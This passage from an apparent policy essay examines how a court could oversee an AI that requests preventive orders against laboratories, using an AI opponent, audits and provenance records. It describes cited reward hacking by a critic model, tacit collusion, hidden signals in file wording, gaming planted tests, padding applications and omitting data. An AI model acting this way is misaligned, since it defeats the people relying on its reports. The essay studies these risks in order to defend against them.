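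The order of speeches could matter too. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. That would be worrying for a liberty advocate, who would normally speak second, in response to the AI's application. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the gap may have arisen because those two were easier. Earlier research found that AI judges can favour whoever speaks second. A court could avoid the issue by having both sides submit their opening arguments at the same time.

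### What a liberty advocate would need

The two most valuable powers are probably access to everything the AI holds and the ability to obtain what it never collected. In the earlier example of 100 suspicious cases, the AI read the project records in only half of them and kept quiet about the 30 laboratories it cleared. If the advocate reports everything it finds, the results depend on its powers:

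| Advocate's powers | Orders granted | Unwarranted orders |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate, or no access to the AI's files | 100 | 60 |
| Can see everything the AI holds | 70 | 30 |
| Can also obtain the 50 unread sets of records | 40 | 0 |

Access to the AI's files lets the advocate identify the 30 laboratories the AI had already cleared, but it doesn't help the 30 harmless laboratories whose records the AI never read. The example favors the advocate by assuming that the records settle every case and that the court can obtain them without warning anyone. Where secrecy prevents that, the advocate would face the same restrictions that have frustrated human special advocates.

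The advocate also needs its own computing budget. If the prevention AI can use a thousand times more computation to build a case than the advocate can use to test it, the advocate may only have time to check the parts the AI chose to emphasise. The theory of debate suggests a budget at least comparable to the AI's, and larger if the AI's argument has many parts. The prevention AI's operator should not control that budget, because the operator could easily win more cases by cutting it.

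The advocate may not need to be smarter than the AI. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic of equal ability helped as long as it was better than the judge. Using the same model for both roles is still risky because the two might share errors.

The hardest choice is what to reward. An advocate that earns its reward whenever the panel refuses an order has a strong reason to search for innocent explanations, as the economic theory recommends. It also has a reason to fight orders against real threats. Rewarding it for accurate rulings would remove that conflict. A simple version would give the advocate one point for each unwarranted order it prevents and take away three points for each real threat that goes ahead because of its objections. If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, objecting pays only when:

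1 × (1 − *p*) > 3 × *p*, or *p* < 25%

That is also the panel's threshold for granting an order, so the advocate would oppose the orders the panel should refuse and concede the rest. If the panel used a different threshold, the penalty would have to change too.

This scheme works only if someone eventually learns which threats were real. After a 90-day suspension, the panel may never find out whether a laboratory would have released anything. A developer could instead train the advocate on closed cases with known answers, though there may be few of those and they may not resemble new threats.

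Another option is to reward the advocate for useful evidence whichever way the panel rules. A project record that explains a suspicious purchase would earn credit once someone independent had confirmed it, and a vague objection would earn nothing. This keeps much of the advocate's incentive to search for evidence. But the advocate might still hide evidence of danger, so the court would also have to require it to disclose whatever it found.

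### Would a paid opponent manufacture doubt?

An AI advocate rewarded for opposing every application could persuade a panel to ignore a real attack. An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that an AI can learn this kind of behaviour. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. In some runs the model also played a critic, whose reward increased with how often the judge rejected the answer.

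The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Early in training it often did so, but the reward eventually overrode the instructions. By the end, the critic rarely conceded and complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the question. A court could expect something similar if it told a liberty advocate to be fair but rewarded it when judges refused the measures.

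However, the same experiment found that an imperfect critic was better than none. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge, often by inserting text that impersonated the judge. The judge became worse at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%. This suggests that a prevention AI might learn fewer tricks if an opponent exposed them during training. It is weaker evidence of how the critic would affect an individual ruling.

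The harm from indiscriminate doubt depends on how many of the AI's applications are warranted. Suppose the AI makes 40 applications, 10 of which involve real threats, and the advocate's objections lead the panel to refuse half of them at random. On average, that prevents 15 unwarranted orders and lets five real threats through. Since the panel considers a missed threat three times as bad as an unwarranted order, the two effects cancel out, and an advocate whose objections were even slightly better than random would help. But if the AI had investigated thoroughly and applied only in the 10 real cases, the same advocate would let five attacks through and prevent no unwarranted orders. The panel would not know whether the AI had screened its applications this carefully.

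One way to reduce the danger is to let the advocate concede. Elasky and colleagues studied critics that could agree with an answer, and these critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers rather than by inventing objections to right ones. However, they had not been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues show that allowing an advocate to concede does little if it loses its reward whenever it does so. They also used the correct answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge resisted persuasion or was inconsistent.

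The prevention AI could also have a right of reply. Letting the model rebut the critic made the weak judge's decisions more reliable, even though the rebuttals included accusations and words in all capitals. It made no difference with the stronger judge.

Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. A court could partly avoid this problem by pairing a short argument with a separate file of evidence, as long as somebody checked the file.

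Reputation might restrain an advocate that appears in many cases. *A Theory of Advocates* models a biased adviser to a planner who makes a series of important decisions. The planner learns over time how accurate the advice is, which weakens the adviser's incentive to distort it. A single AI advocate could appear in hundreds of hearings and build a record much faster than a human lawyer. A panel could then give less weight to an advocate that had argued for liberty as hard when the threat was obvious as when it was doubtful. Judging that record again requires reliable information about past cases, and an advocate could behave well in minor cases to save its credibility for one it badly wanted to win.

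Finally, an advocate could win by asking for more records until it was too late to stop an attack. The panel could respond by granting a closure of a few days while the advocate investigates. The advocate would have a reason to finish quickly if its reward fell with each day a harmless laboratory stayed shut.

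## Why might the prevention AI and the liberty advocate fail together?

A liberty advocate is useful only when it catches something the prevention AI got wrong or left out. It could fail because the two AIs have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Both could then miss the same flaw while doing their best. The advocate could also notice the flaw and say nothing because the two AIs are colluding, or cooperating, by agreement or tacitly, against the panel's interest in an accurate ruling.

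Either way, the panel would see an application that had apparently survived a challenge. But the remedies differ, because better incentives only help if the advocate can see the flaw and has a reason to keep quiet about it. If it can't see the flaw, it needs to be more perceptive.

### How often both AIs miss a flaw

Suppose an application relies on a faulty laboratory test, and each AI would overlook a flaw like this 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook it in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. Let *p* be each AI's chance of missing the flaw and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

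chance that both miss it = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the prevention AI and the advocate each miss 10% of accidental flaws, both will miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, and 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The difference matters more to the panel than these figures suggest, because any accidental flaw in a filed application is one the prevention AI has already missed. An independent advocate would catch 90% of those flaws, but a correlated one would catch only 45%.

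Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was only 2.2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer, but 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a second dataset of 349 open models, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture 7.6, and high accuracy about 5.

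*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Some of this apparent similarity may come from errors in the official answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree with each other and all be marked wrong.

When models make the same errors, they also harm the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a harmless laboratory that looks suspicious to one AI may look suspicious to every AI that reviews it.

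### Newer models and different developers

The models in those studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

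Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of this correlation. If 4% of those answers were wrong, and the models independently misjudged 4% of the questions, the measured correlation would still be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the answers hardly changed their result for a group of weaker models, but such mistakes would matter more for models that are nearly always right.

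Experiments with software show how AIs from different companies can come to share a flaw. In a 1986 experiment, programmers who worked separately wrote programs that tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), running a million test cases on the 48 programs that passed an initial check. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs shared the most common bug, which was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification, which every agent had read. Similarly, two AIs from different companies might misread an unclear legal test or a badly labelled purchase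 record in the same way.

A second opinion can still help when errors are correlated. In the same experiment, a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Votes among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

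### Forecasts that are wrong in the same direction

A panel also has reason not to be reassured if the advocate's own estimate of the threat is close to the prevention AI's, because both may be wrong in the same way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.

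When someone averages *n* equally noisy forecasts, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would be just as informative:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

So three such models are worth little more than one, and adding more would never raise the figure above 1.3.

All three models also overestimated how often events occur, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they all share. If both AIs overestimated a threat by 12 points, they could agree on 25%, the panel's threshold, when the right figure was 13%.

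The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some forecasting error is unavoidable. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without any blind spot. Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1–0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. The models also worked from only a short description of each question. Human forecasters on the same site made much smaller errors, though, so some of what the models got wrong was knowable.

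*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still make similar forecasts: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar predictions on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but removing it did the most harm to the forecasts of the best combination of models, because its predictions differed more from the others'. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strong correlations between models on a different task, estimating unknown quantities, and no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

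| Models | Task | Error correlation | Forecasts or judgements | Worth, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three older leading models (Spiro) | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 15 small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Three newer leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Five weaker open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |

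Fewer models share the tendency to overestimate. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models whether scientific advances were feasible. GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards yes, while most of the others leaned towards no. None of these studies measured bias on questions about threats, so a court would have to measure it in its own two AIs.

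### Why an advocate might keep quiet

Economists have studied collusion between a supervisor and the person they supervise since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an employer who can't judge a worker's output and hires an engineer to inspect a sample of it. The worker can do the engineer hidden favours in return for a good report. If the engineer can always conceal faulty pieces and the employer never learns the true quality, no payment to the engineer will make the inspections informative. The employer can do better if they later observe something related to quality and tie the engineer's pay to it.

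In a prevention hearing, the panel corresponds to the employer in Tirole's example, the prevention AI to the worker and the advocate to the engineer. The bad version of the example may apply, since the panel might never learn whether a suspended laboratory was dangerous.

Tirole notes that the favours are usually not money, because money leaves evidence. Workers avoid making trouble for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with. A prevention AI could offer an advocate easy wins. Suppose it adds ten weak applications to the 40 it is trying to get approved, 30 of which are unwarranted. The advocate defeats the ten and concedes the rest, so it wins every case it contests while all 30 unwarranted orders go through. The AIs could both drift into this without discussing it if training rewarded each of them over many hearings.

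Whether the advocate has a reason to accept the deal depends on what the court rewards. An advocate judged by the share of its objections that succeed would benefit from the deal. One that earned a point for each unwarranted order it prevented would give up as many as 30 points by accepting, so the prevention AI would have to offer it something worth more.

Several conditions would make collusion easier:

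- **Repeated dealings.** Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce unwritten deals, because each side can punish the other next time.
- **A common developer.** A company that sells the prevention AI may prefer an advocate that doesn't embarrass it. If the two AIs are copies of one model, each may also be able to predict what the other will do without exchanging a message.
- **Shared goals.** A developer may train both AIs to treat mass death as the worst possible outcome. The advocate might then let a doubtful order through for the same reason the prevention AI requested it.
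- **Private channels.** The advocate has to read the prevention AI's files, so a court can't cut off communication completely. It can record everything that passes between them, but a signal hidden in the wording of a file might escape a human reader.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports an inspection's findings from one who agrees not to inspect. A court could uncover misreporting by comparing the advocate's notes with its submissions. An advocate that never opened the project records would have nothing incriminating in its notes, so the court would also need to check what the advocate had examined.

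AIs might cooperate even without a reward. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that AI models sometimes act to protect another model without being told to. A replication confirmed this and found that the tendency was stronger after good past cooperation and that models protected human colleagues about as much as AI ones. This looks more like a general reluctance to harm colleagues than loyalty among AIs. An advocate with that reluctance might soften an objection that could get the prevention AI shut down. An ordinary refusal of a preventive measure would not carry that risk, so it may help to keep the advocate's casework separate from decisions about whether to retire the AI.

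### Making a deal harder

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing oversight among several regulators can make collusion harder, because each has less discretion and they compete. A court could appoint two liberty advocates from different developers, so that the prevention AI would have to win over both. This would cost about twice as much, and the two advocates might still miss the same flaws if their errors were correlated.

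A court could also vary the advocate's reward from case to case without telling the prevention AI. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) models a criminal who can bribe an investigator to destroy evidence. If the authorities vary the investigator's incentives at random, the criminal doesn't know how large a bribe to offer. This can reduce corruption, but whether it is the best policy depends on what the criminal and investigator already know privately. Varying the advocate's reward would do little if the advocate cooperates with the prevention AI because the two share goals.

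*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) suggests that when colluders can talk but cannot pay each other, an employer could penalise evaluations that match the evaluated worker's private information too closely. That signal would be hard to use with the liberty advocate, because the advocate needs access to the prevention AI's files to do its job, and a close match might only show that it had read them.

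### What independence costs

Choosing an advocate from a different developer removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the evidence suggests it does less to reduce shared errors. A court would do better to measure how much the candidates' errors overlap. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of one leading model and one weaker open model had an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 models to 3.8. Yet a vote of three leading models was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than a vote of all 11 (91.5%). A weaker advocate might make different mistakes from the prevention AI and still be unable to find a subtle flaw.

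Using different sources of evidence can guard against errors in the evidence itself, which using different models can't. If a supplier recorded the wrong product code, two independent AIs that read the same invoice would both be misled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, reports that giving AIs separate pieces of evidence reduces herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. An advocate could therefore form a first view from records it had obtained itself, and only then open the prevention AI's file. This takes time, may warn a real attacker, and intrudes a second time on laboratories that are mostly harmless.

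A human-led advocate has a career to lose, can interview a laboratory's staff, and may notice things that AIs tend to miss. But humans may have some of the same biases, since the models learned from human writing. Spiro found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT's release, had overestimated most on largely the same subjects as the models. That comparison covered only five subject areas, and the overlap could be due to chance. A human who relies on an AI to read 10,000 records will also inherit that AI's errors.

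People can make a strong AI's work worse, too. In a contest to predict the success of business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that averaging the best human's ranking with the best AI's gave worse predictions than the AI alone. Pointing out a specific error is different, because the panel can check the advocate's point instead of averaging two judgements.

Rotation is one of Tirole's remedies for long relationships. He also cites the anonymous review of journal articles, which makes each encounter between author and referee effectively a one-off. A court could assign advocates at random, keep the assignment secret and remove the prevention AI's name from the file. Rotating among copies of one model would leave the blind spots unchanged, and there may be few suitable models to choose from. Frequent changes also lose what an advocate has learned about the prevention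 AI's habits. If the advocate is an AI, a court could erase its memory of past dealings while human staff kept a record of its performance. The staff would then have to decide what to tell the next advocate.

### Planting flawed applications

The most direct test is to give the advocate applications with known flaws and count how often it objects. An advocate that misses 10% of flaws has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so catching all 30 would be good evidence that it misses fewer than 10%. The court should mix in sound applications, because an advocate that objects to everything would also catch every planted flaw.

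When testing the advocate, the choice of flaws matters more than the number. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the advocate would catch 95% of the flaws that the prevention AI also notices, but only 45% of those it misses. A test using flaws that any good AI would notice would therefore make the advocate look excellent. Testers could instead insert flaws into the prevention AI's drafts, see which ones it fails to notice, and test the advocate on those. If the prevention AI misses one flaw in ten, collecting 30 such cases would take about 300 attempts. The test still wouldn't measure how well the advocate catches flaws that the testers had never thought of.

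Collusion could also defeat the test if the prevention AI marked its genuine applications with a subtle turn of phrase, so that the advocate could object to the planted ones and let the genuine ones pass. Testers could make this harder by inserting flaws into genuine applications. They could also reword some applications while keeping the facts the same. If the advocate objected more often to the reworded versions, that would suggest it had been responding to something other than the evidence.

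Someone would have to withdraw the planted applications before the panel closed a real laboratory, and the tests would take up hearing time that urgent cases might need. The people who chose the advocate would look bad if it failed, so they probably should not run the tests. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) provides some support for this separation. In its model of dangerous industries, using separate monitors before and after an accident made a later investigation more likely and helped prevent a company from capturing its regulators.

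### Reading agreement and disagreement

In the example of 40 applications, ten involve real threats. Suppose the other 30 each contain a flaw that the prevention AI missed. The advocate concedes the ten real threats and any case in which it misses the flaw too.

| Relationship between the AIs' errors | Cases the advocate concedes | Real threats among them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13 | 77% |
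| Correlation of 0.5 | 26.5 | 38% |
| Identical errors, or full collusion | 40 | 25% |

If the errors are independent, the advocate's agreement raises the chance of a real threat from 25% to 77%. With a correlation of 0.5 it raises the chance only to 38%, and with identical errors it leaves the chance at 25%. A panel with a 25% threshold would grant every conceded application in all three cases, issuing on average 3, 16.5 or 30 unwarranted orders respectively. The panel could not tell from a single hearing which case it was in.

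The prevention AI and the liberty advocate could disagree often and still make correlated errors. If the advocate's estimate were always 15 points below the prevention AI's, the two would disagree in every case, yet their errors would be perfectly correlated. An advocate trained to oppose everything could contest all 40 applications on trivial grounds and still miss the same 30 flaws as the prevention AI.

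Judges can fail together even when the measured correlation between their votes is low. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on selected examples to mimic a group of AI judges failing together. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. A panel would learn more by comparing how often the advocate objects to flawed applications with how often it objects to sound ones. If it objected to 80% of both, its objections would give the panel no information about which applications were flawed.

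## How can a court check evidence that the AI itself collected?

A court can fairly easily establish that nobody has altered a record the AI submits. It is harder to establish that the record is typical of what the AI found, and hardest to learn what the AI never looked for. The most useful checks work only if the court sets them up before the AI starts investigating.

### From the drain to the hearing

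Suppose the prevention AI has had sensors in the drains outside the 40 laboratories for 90 days, each taking one reading a day. One sensor picks up genetic material that resembles a dangerous microbe. A program compares the trace with a reference library and calculates how much better it fits the dangerous microbe than a harmless relative. The AI then writes in its application that a dangerous organism "was detected". Mistakes or manipulation can enter at four stages:

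| Stage | What could go wrong | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Waste from the building next door reaches the sensor | A court investigator inspects the site |
| Selection | The AI submits three alarms and leaves out 87 clean readings | A separate custodian holds all the raw readings |
| Analysis | The reference library lacks a common harmless microbe | An outside team re-analyses the raw data |
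| Summary | "Resembles" becomes "was detected" | Checkers compare each claim with its source |

Requiring a source for every factual claim, as the FBI's Woods Procedures do, would catch only the last of these. A contaminated reading would pass the check because its source would contain the same false alarm.

AI systems already make choices like these without reporting them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run computing experiments and write up the results. Both sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data they had received, and did not mention it in their write-ups. Both also favoured experiments that had scored well on the final test, which makes a method look better than it is.

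The researchers then had an AI auditor look for such faults. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. A panel that reads only the application is in much the same position as the auditor with only the paper. Full records would help, but the auditor that had them still got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

### Proving that nobody changed a record

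Digital provenance is the history of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. For the drain readings, a court could establish it like this:

1. The sensor calculates a hash of each reading, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the reading.
2. The sensor signs the hash with a secret key, so that others can confirm which device produced it.
3. The reading goes straight to a custodian who is independent of the AI. The AI works from copies, and the custodian records which ones it opens.
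4. The custodian keeps a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before. Anyone who changes an old entry breaks the link to the next one.
5. The custodian regularly deposits the latest hash with the court. Otherwise, whoever keeps the log could change an old entry and recalculate all the later hashes.

Few AI agents keep records this good. *Right to History* (2026) reviewed several systems for running and controlling agents and found that none produced a lasting, tamper-evident record that outsiders could verify. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that packages an agent's run so that an auditor can verify it offline and replay it. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. But Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

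Evidence with perfect provenance can still be unrepresentative. If a sensor outside a harmless laboratory gives two or three false alarms in 90 days, the AI could submit only those readings, all with valid signatures.

Provenance does not make a log complete either, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken link. The remedy is to compare the log with records from other systems. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from a chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none on file, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out. An auditor can catch the exception because the agent did not write all three records.

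Zhao also explains that for an auditor to check an assurance, it has to specify the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. "The AI investigated thoroughly" is too vague. "Between 1 August and 31 October, the AI opened every project record that the custodian held for the 40 laboratories" comes much closer. A single unopened record would disprove this claim, but proving it requires a complete access log. If part of the log is missing and the rest shows no exception, the panel should treat the claim as undecided.

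### How many claims to check

A panel rarely has time to check every claim in a long application, so it could check some at random. If a share *u* of the claims is unsupported and the panel checks *n* of them:

chance of finding at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

When 5% of claims are unsupported, 59 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Rarer problems take far more work:

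| Unsupported claims | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 9 hours 50 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | About 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 500 hours |

These figures are for very long applications. For an application with only 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, 51 checks are enough. Someone other than the AI has to choose which claims to check, and only after the AI has filed. Otherwise, the AI could make sure that those particular claims were sound.

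A panel that finds one unsupported claim still doesn't know how many others there are. If one of 59 checked claims fails, the true share of unsupported claims could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%.

Random checks also treat all claims as equally important. If the whole case depends on one false claim out of 200, a random check of 59 will miss it about 70% of the time. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest. A panel could similarly identify the claims that, if false, would bring the threat probability below 25%, and check all of those first.

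The standard also warns that auditors can examine an error and fail to recognise it. If checkers notice only four in five of the unsupported claims they examine, the panel needs 74 checks instead of 59. An AI could also pad its application with true but trivial claims. Adding 800 of these to the 200 would cut the chance that 59 checks find a problem from 97% to 46%.

### Finding what the AI left out

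Checking all 1,000 claims would not reveal evidence the AI omitted. According to the PCAOB standard, auditors likewise cannot detect items missing from a company's accounts by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor can start from shipping documents, because they cover goods that left the warehouse whether or not anyone recorded the sale.

A custodian could give a court something similar. In the earlier example of 100 suspicious cases, the custodian's index would list 100 sets of project records. The access log would show that the AI had opened 50, and the application would cite 20. A computer could compare the three lists in seconds and find 30 sets that the AI opened but did not cite, all of which clear a laboratory, and 50 that it never opened.

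The comparison is less useful when the AI has opened a very large number of records. If it read 10,000 and 40 of them contradict its case, a panel that checked 59 at random would have only a 21% chance of finding at least one of the 40. It would have to check 748 for a 95% chance. A liberty advocate with access to the log could probably do better by searching for particular innocent explanations, such as a vaccine project.

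The log would be more useful if it also covered the AI's decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's rejected plans and how the information it retrieved affected its choices. If the AI had considered reading the project records and rejected the plan, the advocate would have a reason to examine them. But the AI could leave things out of its account of its reasoning too, so the custodian's record of what the AI opened is better evidence.

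A court could also require the AI to disclose evidence against its own case. In US criminal cases, *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence of innocence and evidence that undermines their witnesses, and they can violate this rule even when acting in good faith. A prevention AI could technically comply by handing over 10,000 documents, only one of which matters. To prevent this, the court could require a short list of the facts that most weaken the AI's case, then check whether the advocate finds a more damaging fact in the files.

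A duty to disclose doesn't cover evidence the AI never collected, so the court would also need to impose a duty to search. For example, the AI would have to read a laboratory's project records before applying for a preventive measure, or explain why it couldn't. But a standard list of searches would cover only the innocent explanations somebody thought of in advance.

### An investigator who works for the court

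In inquisitorial legal systems, an official directs the investigation instead of leaving it to the two sides. In France, for example, an investigating judge handles the most serious criminal cases and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. A court investigator in the laboratory case could read the 50 unopened sets of records, question the equipment supplier and test the drain for contamination.

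Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests that a neutral investigator may have too little reason to keep searching under this arrangement. The court could address this by letting the AI and the liberty advocate request searches, which the investigator would carry out, reporting the results to both. Both sides would have a reason to keep the search going, but neither would control the results.

For a random sample of applications, the investigator could examine the raw records before seeing the AI's argument, as the liberty advocate might. If 30 such investigations found no serious omission, the court could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of applications contained one that this kind of investigation would find.

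Outside scientists could similarly re-analyse the drain readings using a different reference library. The court would withhold the AI's conclusion from them and mix in readings from drains that no laboratory uses. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the label "verified" always come with a statement of who checked the result, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the AI and when they stopped checking.

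### What courts have let defendants see

Criminal defendants have fought for years, with mixed results, for access to software that helped convict or imprison them. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the software was COMPAS, which rates how likely people are to reoffend. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge cited the rating among the reasons for refusing probation. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighed his answers.

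The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. It also barred judges from using such a score as the deciding factor in whether someone could live safely in the community, and required reports to include a warning to judges that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

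That compromise would not work for a panel with a 25% grant threshold, because the AI's number can easily be the deciding factor there. In an ex parte hearing, the laboratories could not even check the inputs.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) went further. Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker offered to let a defence expert inspect the source code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes, under video surveillance, and would owe $1 million for any breach of confidentiality. The court instead held that a defendant who shows a specific need can have the code under a protective order, which lets experts examine it but forbids them to share it.

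The court cited earlier cases in which outside reviewers had found errors in the code of a breathalyser and two other DNA programs. STRmix (2021), the maker of one of those programs, replied that the briefs in the case made some incorrect statements about its software.

Later rulings have not settled how much access defendants should get. In March 2026, according to ISHI News' *How Courts Decide Reliability*, a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors could use TrueAllele evidence. FindLaw's text of *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* shows that the defence got the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and access to a computer running the program with about 27,000 other DNA profiles, but not the source code. The court considered this enough because the defence could test whether the program worked. Five other programs had also given similar results, although TrueAllele's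 own maker had run them. The ruling also set a fairly low bar, since evidence does not have to be right to be reliable enough to use in court.

In *State v. Tybear Miles*, a facial recognition search had helped police identify a murder suspect. In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools the police had used and how they had used them, even though prosecutors did not plan to rely on the search at trial. The court refused access to the source code for now because the defence had not shown that it needed it. One search had ranked Miles only eighth among ten possible matches, which a bare statement that the software had matched him would not reveal. The state police had no record of the search.

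Prosecutors can lose a conviction because of poor records. In August 2025, a Maryland appeals court reversed a robbery conviction after the state disclosed its use of facial recognition late and incompletely. Berman writes in *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose* that the state lost because it insisted it did not know which program the police had used.

A prevention AI's source code would probably be the least useful thing to demand. A modern AI's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that it learned in training, and nobody can read those as a programmer reads code. The panel would learn more from the kind of information at issue in *Miles*, including what the AI searched and which other suspects it considered, and from testing the AI as the defence could in *Anderson*.

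### Analysis that people can't repeat

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which its creator estimated would take one person eight and a half years to read. A prevention AI might base a conclusion on millions of records, which no team could check by hand.

Replaying the AI's analysis on the same data can confirm that it reported its result accurately, but will repeat any mistake in the method. Testing the method on cases with known answers is more informative, but requires many of them. In an earlier example, only one harmless laboratory in 1,000 showed a suspicious pattern of purchases, yet most of the flagged laboratories were innocent. To be 95% confident that a method flags fewer than one harmless laboratory in 1,000, testers would have to try it on 2,995 harmless laboratories without a false alarm. They would also have far too few real plots to measure how many the method misses.

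### Secrecy and delay

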